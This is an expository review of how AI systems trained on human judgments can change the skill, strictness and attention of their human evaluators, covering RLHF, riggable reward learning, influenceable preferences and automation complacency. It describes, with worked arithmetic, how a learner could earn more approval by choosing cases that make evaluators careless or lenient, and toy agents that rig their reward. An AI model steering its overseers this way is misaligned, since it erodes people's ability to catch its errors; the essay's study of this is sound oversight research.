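# How learning systems change the competence of the humans who supervise them

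## How a learner can change its evaluator

Many AI systems learn partly from human judgment. People label examples for them, rate their answers or approve the actions they propose, and developers use those judgments in training. Here, such a system is called a *learner* and the person who judges it an *evaluator*. Evaluators change over time. They gain or lose practice, become more trusting or more suspicious, and get tired. The learner influences these changes because it determines much of what evaluators see. Training methods usually assume that an evaluator's judgments may be noisy but don't get better or worse over time.

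### Once round the loop

The training of modern chatbots developed from an experiment with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a learner to master tasks without seeing a score. Software cut the learner's behaviour into clips one or two seconds long and sent pairs to a contractor, who marked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the contractor's choices. The learner then changed its behaviour to earn a higher predicted reward, and the next clips came from the changed learner. A contractor took three to five seconds over an average pair, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

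The reward model contains a small theory of the human. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the chance that the human prefers clip 1 is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

so a large difference in reward makes the choice nearly certain. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which means that the model expects the worse clip to win at least 5% of the time, however obvious the comparison. That 10% is a constant. It does not depend on how many clips the contractor has already judged, or on which clips the software chose to send. For an afternoon's work this is a fair simplification. It is harder to defend for people who rate outputs for months.

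When applied to language models, the method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant, and AI raters supply some of the preferences. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the ratings for the latest models comes from humans, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

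Developers want ratings of outputs from the model they are training, or a closely related one, so they collect ratings repeatedly. In Lambert's example of a typical contract, the data arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. A professional evaluator may therefore spend weeks rating outputs from a model that keeps changing, partly in response to earlier ratings. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question.

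A learner can also choose which cases a human labels, an approach called *active learning*. According to the survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025), the aim is to train the best possible model with the least labelling, usually by picking cases on which the model is most uncertain or cases unlike those people have already labelled. Language models can now also write new queries instead of drawing on a fixed pool. Christiano and colleagues selected for uncertainty by training several reward models and sending the contractor the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

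In *selective prediction*, or deferral, the AI answers the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on the task of checking whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. Their AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. Sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, 280 out of 1,918, went to human raters. Deferral involves no learning unless someone feeds the human answers back into the system's training.

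### Three channels from the learner to the human

A learner can change its evaluator through *query choice*, its selection of which cases go to a human. A rule that sends the cases the learner is uncertain about gives the evaluator mostly hard and ambiguous ones. An agent that asks permission for every routine step gives its evaluator long runs of correct outputs. The two evaluators get different practice and come to expect errors at different rates.

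A learner can also change its evaluator by displaying confidence, whether through a percentage, a verdict, a fluent explanation or an assured tone. An evaluator who learns to rely on these signs may look less closely at everything else. Whether this reliance is justified depends largely on *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Signs of competence can also be accidental. Lambert notes that users can think a model less intelligent when it replies too fast, and that researchers have not studied well how small interface changes affect users.

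The last channel is the *curriculum*, meaning the order and mix of cases, with or without feedback, through which an evaluator gains experience. A year of query choices amounts to a course of training even if nobody designed it as one, and the evaluator may never be told which of their judgments were right.

These effects on the evaluator don't require the learner to model human psychology or aim to change it. Engineers set most of the rules by hand, usually to save labelling time.

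### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The worry that a machine can erode its supervisor's competence predates all of these methods. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this concern in industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Automation leaves the operator with two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and undermines the operator's ability to do both.

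Taking over from a machine requires skill, and unused skill decays. Bainbridge wrote that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may now be an inexperienced one. Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, since people recall best what they use often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. When operators do have to take over, conditions are likely to be abnormal, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour, and argued that operators will not effectively monitor a system that has long run acceptably. (Psychologists now call this *automation complacency*, and later experiments have measured it.) Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much,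 because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The problem also takes time to appear. The supervisors of 1983 had mostly run their plants by hand before the automation arrived, and Bainbridge thought they were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. An automated system could look safe for years because its supervisors had learned from the manual work it replaced. The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training humans.

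Bainbridge's five-page paper relies on other people's findings and reports no new experiment. If its central premise is right and use and feedback build knowledge, then a system that gives people plenty of both should make them better. Bainbridge makes this point about plants where frequent alarms keep the operators thinking about the process. A learner that sends an evaluator many instructive cases and later reveals the answers could likewise raise the evaluator's skill. Whether a learner raises or lowers skill depends on the three channels, and experiments are needed to find out.

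AI has revived this argument. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists reduced practice and missing feedback among the causes of *deskilling*, in which people who have worked with an AI for a while become worse at doing the work without it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, uses the argument to criticize the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but largely assumes that the overseer's competence stays stable relative to the machine's capability.

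In the plants Bainbridge described, a tired operator could miss a fault, but the miss did not make similar faults more likely, because the machines did not learn from their operators. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf and ask for approval along the way, can learn from such lapses. A user who scrutinises a plan when alert, and may withhold approval, will approve it quickly when tired if the rationale reads fluently. If training counts both kinds of approval as success, the system can drift towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which weaken scrutiny further. The developer wanted correct actions that users had scrutinised well, but training measures approval, so this drift can happen without any developer intending it.

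Mitchell and colleagues rightly call this loop "potential", since they argue for it but don't measure it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while with an agent the user has to authorise a sequence of actions as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect a heavier load on the user, but it doesn't show whether that load makes people's judgment worse, or by how much.

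### Harder outputs, a moved criterion, or lost skill

Suppose a company's evaluators were right 80% of the time in January and 71% in June. They may not have changed at all, even though their accuracy fell.

In DeepMind's fact-checking study, the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 sentences that the AI would have deferred to them. The raters and their ratings were the same in both cases, and only the selection of sentences differed. A manager who switched on deferral would see the raters' accuracy fall by nine points, even though they were just as good as before.

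Accuracy can also move because the evaluator has become more or less willing to reject things. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed for studies of perception, separates that willingness from skill. Imagine that each output gives the evaluator some impression of faultiness. Right outputs mostly give a weak impression and wrong outputs a stronger one, but the two ranges overlap. The evaluator rejects whatever exceeds a certain threshold. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator catches, and F the share of right outputs that the evaluator rejects by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas that matter:

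d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two ranges, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the evaluator cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. An evaluator with a positive c needs strong evidence of a fault before rejecting an output, and so approves readily.

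Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of right ones, and 10% of all outputs are wrong. Some months later, the evaluator catches only 60% of them. The table shows two ways this could have happened, with counts per 1,000 outputs. A *missed error* is a wrong output that the evaluator accepts, and a *false alarm* is a right output that the evaluator rejects.

| Evaluator | H | F | d′ | c | Overall accuracy | Missed errors | False alarms |
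|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 20 | 180 |
| Later, moved criterion | 60% | 7% | 1.73 | 0.61 | 90% | 40 | 63 |
| Later, lost sensitivity | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 | 78% | 40 | 180 |

The evaluator with the moved criterion tells wrong outputs from right ones about as well as before, but has become more lenient. Missed errors have doubled, yet overall accuracy has risen by ten points, because right outputs are so common that the drop in false alarms outweighs the extra misses. Someone who approved everything without reading it would also score 90%. With a d′ of 1.68 and one output in ten wrong, accuracy is highest at a c of about 1.31, where the evaluator would be right 92% of the time and catch about a third of the errors. This evaluator is still stricter than that, so an employer who rewards raw accuracy encourages further leniency.

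The evaluator who lost sensitivity misses as many errors and raises as many false alarms as before. Accuracy falls by only two points, which would be hard to notice on a dashboard.

Reading c alone would be a mistake, because c can change when the evaluator's threshold has not. In the lost-sensitivity case, c rises from 0 to 0.29 although the evaluator still requires the same strength of impression, 0.84 standard deviations above the typical right output. The rise occurs because wrong outputs now stand out less, which lowers the midpoint from which c is measured. F stays at 20%, which shows that the threshold has not moved.

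The right remedy depends on whether an evaluator's criterion or sensitivity has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity instead.

If the learner receives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, a correct output earns 1 − F on average and an incorrect one 1 − H, so the advantage of being correct is H − F. In the example, this advantage falls from 0.60 to 0.53 with the lenient evaluator and to 0.40 with the one who has lost sensitivity. Both evaluators still reward correct outputs more than incorrect ones on average, but each is now twice as likely to approve an incorrect output.

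The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if both ranges follow a bell curve with the same spread. Graded ratings can be used to test this assumption, but Stanislaw and Todorov point out that plain accept-or-reject data cannot. To compute H and F, someone has to know which outputs were really wrong, for instance by planting *seeded cases* with known answers in the evaluator's work. A lower d′ can mean either that the evaluator is less skilled or that the outputs are harder to judge, because both move the two ranges closer together. To separate these explanations, the evaluator has to face the same cases, or equally difficult ones, at both times.

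In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one written by a human. Typically about three weeks later, the same people rated another six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written one, without being told it was a repeat. Between the two rounds, the team tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to the first set of ratings. The tuning seemed to help, but the score of the unchanged human-written idea had also risen, by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale. After the team corrected for that rise, the gain disappeared.

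The 0.44-point shift is weak evidence that researchers grow more generous. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so it may be chance, and the correction is based on only one idea per person. Still, the result shows how easily *evaluator drift*, a change over time in an evaluator's sensitivity, criterion or standards, could be mistaken for an improvement in the AI.

### Two questions to ask of every study

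Much of the research on people working with AI covers only part of the loop between learner and evaluator, so it helps to check whether the AI in each study was learning at the time and whether the human's judgments trained it.

If the AI was fixed, the study can show that some choice of cases or display of confidence changes people's judgment, but not that a learning AI would come to do the same. If the AI was learning from other data, its outputs may have changed while the evaluator was judging them, but the evaluator's mistakes did not reward it. A missed error could act as a reward, and start the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, only if the evaluator's judgments trained the AI.

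The answer to both questions is no for Bainbridge's plants and DeepMind's fact-checking AI. It is yes for the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues, but that experiment measured how the robots improved, not whether the contractors changed. Zhang and colleagues come closest to studying the whole loop. Their system learned once from the participants' own ratings, and they measured the participants again afterwards. But they could not separate the effect of seeing AI-generated ideas from the effects of growing familiarity with the rating form or of what the participating researchers had read in the meantime.

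## Formal models of a learner that can change its evaluator

Theories of learning from people usually treat the human as a fixed source of noisy labels. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* that traditional active learning assumes a single annotator who knows everything, never tires and labels every case correctly. They compare about 60 strategies that relax these assumptions, many of which include a model of each annotator's accuracy. Some models give each annotator a single accuracy, while others let it vary with the true answer (someone may recognise a handwritten 1 more reliably than a 7) or with the difficulty of the case. But 19 of the 21 entries in the survey's overview of annotator models hold accuracy constant throughout the labelling.

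In one of the two exceptions, the annotator's accuracy drifts at random, regardless of which cases they have labelled. The other exception is a model for groups, and it is the only one of these models in which the learner's choices affect how an annotator's accuracy changes. The system pairs the strongest annotator for a query with the weakest so that the weaker one can learn.

Developers can work around a constant error rate. If annotators each mislabel one case in five, independently, a majority vote removes many of the mistakes, and an estimate of the error rate from the first week still holds in the last. If accuracy changes, the estimate goes out of date and labels from different weeks are no longer comparable. If the queries themselves cause the change, each query gives the learner information and also affects how accurately the annotator will judge the next output.

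### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed an agent that learns what it should maximise while already maximising it. In their model, a reward function scores a complete history of actions and observations. A learning process, ρ, assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions based on such a history. The problem is that the history includes the agent's own actions, so the agent can affect those probabilities.

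The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal. A child who has settled on it will collect a reward of 10, compared with 1 for a child who has settled on medicine.

Suppose the parents agree with each other, though the child doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that the child cannot alter. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, the environment μ alone determines the probability of each reward function R, through some distribution η, and the agent's beliefs after a history h are an average over the environments it might be in:

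P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ), summed over all μ,

where ξ is the agent's prior belief about the environment. Its actions can change what it knows about the right reward function, but not which one is right.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask, and does best by asking the mother. This process is *riggable* because the reward function the agent can expect to end up with depends on its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. In an *unriggable* process, that expectation is the same under every policy.

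Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the career. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same optimal behaviour.

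Despite this equivalence, an agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process, as the paper's chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins instead. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

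Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because the remaining 9 points exceed the 1 point available after asking the father. The penalty makes this choice worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. In a small simulated grid, Armstrong and colleagues also tested an agent whose parents would both have said "doctor". It learned to remain undecided by not asking, and to head for the money. This earned it 4.9 points by its own count, but −0.1 by the standard that either parent would have given it.

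When human judgments train a learner, the evaluators' standard plays the role of the parents' answers. The learner can rig that standard by sending outputs to a lenient evaluator instead of a strict one, or by making a strict evaluator lenient. The definition covers both, although neither parent in the example ever changes. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs. Training on repeated batches of ratings can be modified in this way.

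### Reward functions that change with the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the change in the person into the model itself. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, which consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. To this they add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule becomes

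T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action a can move the person from θ to θ′ as well as moving the world from s to s′. The authors are mainly interested in changing preferences, but an evaluator who has become tired or trusting also has a different θ.

Under one formal definition, a policy influences a person if it makes their sequence of cognitive states different from what it would have been had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

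In the main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If training adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total favors exposing him from the third step, although the original Bob would never have wanted it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose judgment counts.

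| Objective | Whose judgment scores each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Favours moving people into states in which they give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people into old views, and can still influence them |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on improving people's judgment, and can still influence them |
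| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | The person in one chosen state | Someone has to choose the state, and the system can still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

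Scoring every step by one unchanging standard can still give a learner a motive to influence a person, because changing the person may be a way to get a high score. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates that life at −10 per step. Two other objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, prevent unwanted influence but have serious drawbacks. A ban on all influence would also stop a learner from showing evaluators cases that improve their judgment.

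This difficulty is partly reduced when the evaluator's job is to check facts. An evaluator who missed an error will usually agree that it was an error once someone points it out, whereas it is hard to say whether the earlier or the later Bob should count. That makes the correct answer easier to defend as a privileged standard. In practice, though, developers have no correct answers for most outputs, which is largely why they pay for ratings. Inaction is also an awkward baseline for paid evaluators, who would have nothing to rate without the system. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice.

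They liken standard RLHF to optimizing final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, and to optimizing myopic reward, because training scores one response at a time. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. Their toy examples show that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often it fails with real people.

### A two-round example

A little arithmetic shows how a learner could gain from a less careful evaluator. Suppose a share p of the learner's outputs are right, and the evaluator accepts all of those and catches a share H of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then

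A = p + (1 − p)(1 − H).

If 70% of outputs are right and the evaluator catches 80% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76. If the evaluator catches 50% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 0.85.

Suppose a learner is evaluated over two rounds and chooses the cases for the first. After an ordinary mix of cases, the evaluator catches 80% of errors in round two. After a long run of easy cases, the evaluator becomes careless and catches only 50%. If 70% of outputs are right and approval in round one is 0.76 in either case, total approval over the two rounds is 1.52 with the ordinary mix and 1.61 with the easy run. Training that maximises the total therefore favours easy cases, although the outputs are no more accurate and missed errors in round two rise from 6 to 15 per 100 outputs. To gain as much approval with the evaluator still catching 80% of errors, the learner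 would have to raise its round-two accuracy from 70% to about 81%.

Training that maximises each round separately gives the learner no such incentive to favour easy cases, because both options yield 0.76 in round one and the learner has already chosen by round two.

An evaluator would probably catch more errors than usual while the cases are easy, which would reduce the learner's approval in round one. But even if the evaluator catches every error in that round, the easy run earns 0.70 + 0.85 = 1.55, still more than the ordinary mix's 1.52. Round-by-round training would then favour the ordinary mix, because the easy run earns less approval in round one.

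The assumption that the evaluator accepts every right output matters more, because under it an approval-seeking learner cannot gain from a more skilled evaluator. Suppose instead that the evaluator rejects 20% of right outputs and catches 80% of wrong ones. If 70% of the learner's outputs are right, its approval rate is 62%. If practice then improves the evaluator's figures to 10% and 90%, the approval rate rises to 66%, because the learner gains more approvals for right outputs than it loses for wrong ones. Approval-based training therefore rewards leniency, and it rewards incompetence in the evaluator only when that incompetence consists of missing errors.

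### What an incentive requires

The incentive in the two-round example arises only if the learner's choices can change the evaluator, later approval depends on that change, and training credits the earlier choice with the later approval.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a graphical test for incentives of this kind. The test uses a diagram of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects, with one node for the agent's decision and others for its utility, the quantity it maximises. The diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. In the paper's example, a recommender's choice of posts affects a user's opinions, which affect how often the user clicks. For an evaluator, the path runs from the choice of cases, through the catch rate, to later approval.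 There is no such path if the choice of cases cannot change the catch rate. There is also none if utility includes only round one, because the catch rate changes afterwards.

The test locates possible incentives but does not measure their strength, and it requires someone to know the arrows already. In the two-round example, the strength is 0.3 times the fall in the catch rate, so a fall of five percentage points would add only 0.015 to approval in round two. Even a small gain can be worthwhile if the change lasts. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting in which the person can change once and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change, however much reward it loses at first. Suppose an easy run reduces approval by 0.06 in round one and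 permanently lowers the catch rate from 80% to 70%. Each later round then gains 0.03, so the total gain exceeds the initial loss by the third later round.

Training a learner to ignore future rewards does not remove every incentive to influence people, because influence can also increase the immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. Likewise, if a fluent answer makes an evaluator check that same answer less carefully, the learner benefits within a single round.

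It is also hard to be sure that training ignores the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between an incentive that is present, meaning that some behaviour would raise performance, and one that is revealed, meaning that the training method would lead the learner to exploit it. Their test is a game in which an agent cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point. The researchers wanted agents that considered only the current step, so an agent passed by defecting.

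Simple learners almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though each one still learned only from its immediate reward. Population-based training ranked the agents by their latest reward, which was higher for those that had cooperated one step earlier, so it tended to copy cooperators. This happened even when it ranked them after every step. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without population-based training. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although the researchers had set the weight on future rewards to zero. An agent that cooperated on one step had usually cooperated on the step before, so Q-learning credited the current choice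 with a reward that the previous one had earned.

Commercial systems can acquire a long horizon in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always shows the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. It picks one video at a time, but each retraining updates its predictions to reflect how sessions unfold under its own choices. They show that under idealised conditions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning ahead. A team would also be selecting over a long horizon if it tried several rules for choosing cases, ran each for a month and kept the one with the highest approval. In the two-round example, the team would keep the easy run, even if every version of the learner had optimised one round at a time.

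### Harm without an incentive

A learner can also make its evaluator worse without being rewarded for it. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive, but Carroll and colleagues include them, because a change in the person that reliably accompanies good performance will occur whether or not it contributes to it.

Active learning shows how this could happen. The simplest method Herde and colleagues describe, uncertainty sampling, sends the human the case with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probabilities spread over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question in which the model gives "yes" a probability q, the entropy in bits is

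−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This equals 1 when q is 50% and about 0.47 when q is 90%, so the evenly balanced case goes to the human. The formula has no term for the evaluator, so it ranks cases the same way whether the evaluator is fresh or has just judged 200 borderline cases in a row. Its value also does not rise if the evaluator's accuracy falls. But if judging many ambiguous cases wears people out, choosing cases this way will still wear them out.

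The harm could compound even without any reward for approval. A tired evaluator labels similar cases inconsistently, which leaves the model uncertain about that kind of case, so the rule sends the evaluator more of them.

When a learner has an incentive to change its evaluator, the change tends towards leniency, because training searches for whatever raises approval. A change that is only a side effect can go either way, and the same stream of hard cases might sharpen the judgement of an evaluator who learns the answers afterwards. Herde and colleagues suggest designing queries to help the annotator too, for instance by asking whether someone is sure of a label when they earlier gave a similar case a different one. Training objectives that remove the incentive would deal with only part of the problem, because side effects could remain. Krueger and colleagues likewise note that removing the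 incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, so it may still occur incidentally.

### The missing law of human change

All of these models take as given how people respond to the learner. Armstrong and colleagues analyse an agent that already has the relevant probabilities, and Everitt and colleagues need to know which variables affect which. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, and they programmed in the rule for how reading changes a user's interests. Carroll and colleagues assume that the person's reward functions, and how they change, are known. They outline how researchers might learn these from data on many people, but researchers would have to observe each person's cognitive state and assume that people in the same state change in the same way. The closest attempt they know of used simulated users.

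Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumption strengthens their argument, since even full knowledge of the person doesn't produce a satisfactory objective. That is a fair answer about what an AI should aim for, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular learner will make its evaluators worse, because that prediction depends on the facts the models assume.

The result of the two-round example depends entirely on the fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50%, which is an invented figure. If easy cases instead rest the evaluator and the catch rate rises to 90%, approval in round two drops to 0.73 and the same training favours the ordinary mix. If carelessness wears off overnight and the rounds are a day apart, the gain disappears. Experiments with people are needed to establish whether a given mix of cases raises or lowers the catch rate, by how much and for how long, and whether false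 alarms change as well.

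## Automation complacency in experiments and in a fatal crash

Someone who supervises a usually reliable machine soon finds that most checks turn up nothing. Checking takes attention away from other work, and skipping a check rarely causes a visible problem, so the person checks less often or less thoroughly. This automation complacency could produce the fall in the catch rate assumed in the two-round example.

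### A flight simulation with an unreliable monitor

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people operated a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The computer missed some, and participants had to catch those. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in detail a 24-person experiment that appears to be the first of the two.

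Each of four gauges had a pointer that normally hovered around the centre. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted away from the centre. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

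For half of the constant-reliability group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, and for the other half it caught 9. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. On average, both groups had about the same number of failures to catch. All participants had practised the three tasks by hand. The researchers told them to focus on steering and fuel now that a computer was monitoring the gauges, but warned them that it was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

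In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In each later block, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

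The team draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea to explain this: people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and each similar experience reinforces that view. People have no reason to revise their first impression of a computer that performs the same way for two hours, but they do have a reason if it gets worse every other block.

Participants whose computer missed seven malfunctions per block caught no higher a percentage of them than participants whose computer missed two. The experiment therefore did not find that people relax in proportion to the machine's reliability, as the simplest account of complacency predicts. But with only 24 people spread over four schedules, it could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

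When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Both groups had also detected malfunctions well during manual practice. They therefore had the skill to see the failures and lost accuracy only when other tasks competed for their attention, which distinguishes complacency from deskilling. A person who has stopped looking at a gauge can't tell a faulty reading from a normal one, so measured sensitivity falls, but it should recover once the person looks again. The detection rates were published without false-alarm rates, so they don't show how far sensitivity fell.

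The computer followed a script, so it was not learning, and the participants' responses did not train it.

### Complacency and automation bias

A later review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains complacency mainly as a result of people attending to other tasks at the expense of the automated one. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if the problem is where people direct their attention, since an expert may read a gauge better than a novice but still has to look at it.

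*Automation bias* is a related failure in the use of decision aids, such as software that recommends an action or warns of a problem. People let the aid's output replace their own search for information. They make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow wrong advice. For example, a human rater might use an AI checker that highlights suspicious sentences. An omission error would be a missed error, where the rater passes a false sentence because the checker left it unmarked. A commission error would be a false alarm, where the rater rejects a true sentence because the checker highlighted it. Automation bias can therefore produce both, whereas complacency mainly produces missed errors.

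Complacency and automation bias overlap, since a rater who assumes there are no errors when the checker flags none has also stopped checking the checker's work. Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as different results of overlapping attentional processes. They report that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. An employer therefore can't assume that a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed, because the same aid may mislead both.

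### How a more accurate machine can make a less accurate pair

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a mathematical argument that improving an AI can make the decisions of the person using it worse. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. The AI supplies a signal s between 0 and 1, and higher values favour the candidate. If p is the share of good candidates and a is the precision of the AI, the probability that a candidate with signal s is good is

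s^(a−1) · p / [s^(a−1) · p + (1 − s)^(a−1) · (1 − p)].

When a is 1, the signal carries no information and the probability stays at p. As a grows, signals push the probability closer to 0 or 1. The recruiter can follow the AI without effort, or spend effort C to examine the candidate and be certain of the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, so the recruiter examines the candidate only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C.

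Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. The table compares results per 1,000 candidates for an AI with a precision of 2 and one with a precision of 3.

| | Less precise AI | More precise AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 75% | 87.5% |
| Candidates the recruiter examines | 800 | 406 |
| Candidates decided on the AI's word | 200 | 594 |
| Share of those decisions that are wrong | 5% | 2.6% |
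| Wrong decisions in total | 10 | 16 |

With the better AI, each unexamined decision is less likely to be wrong, but there are three times as many of them, so total errors rise. Errors fall with a still better AI, and if the AI were 99.9% accurate, the pair would make fewer than one mistake per 1,000 candidates. The pair's accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves.

The result depends on the recruiter always being right when they make an effort. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification and argues that the same tension remains without it. But if people are less accurate than the AI even when they try, extra effort can make decisions worse.

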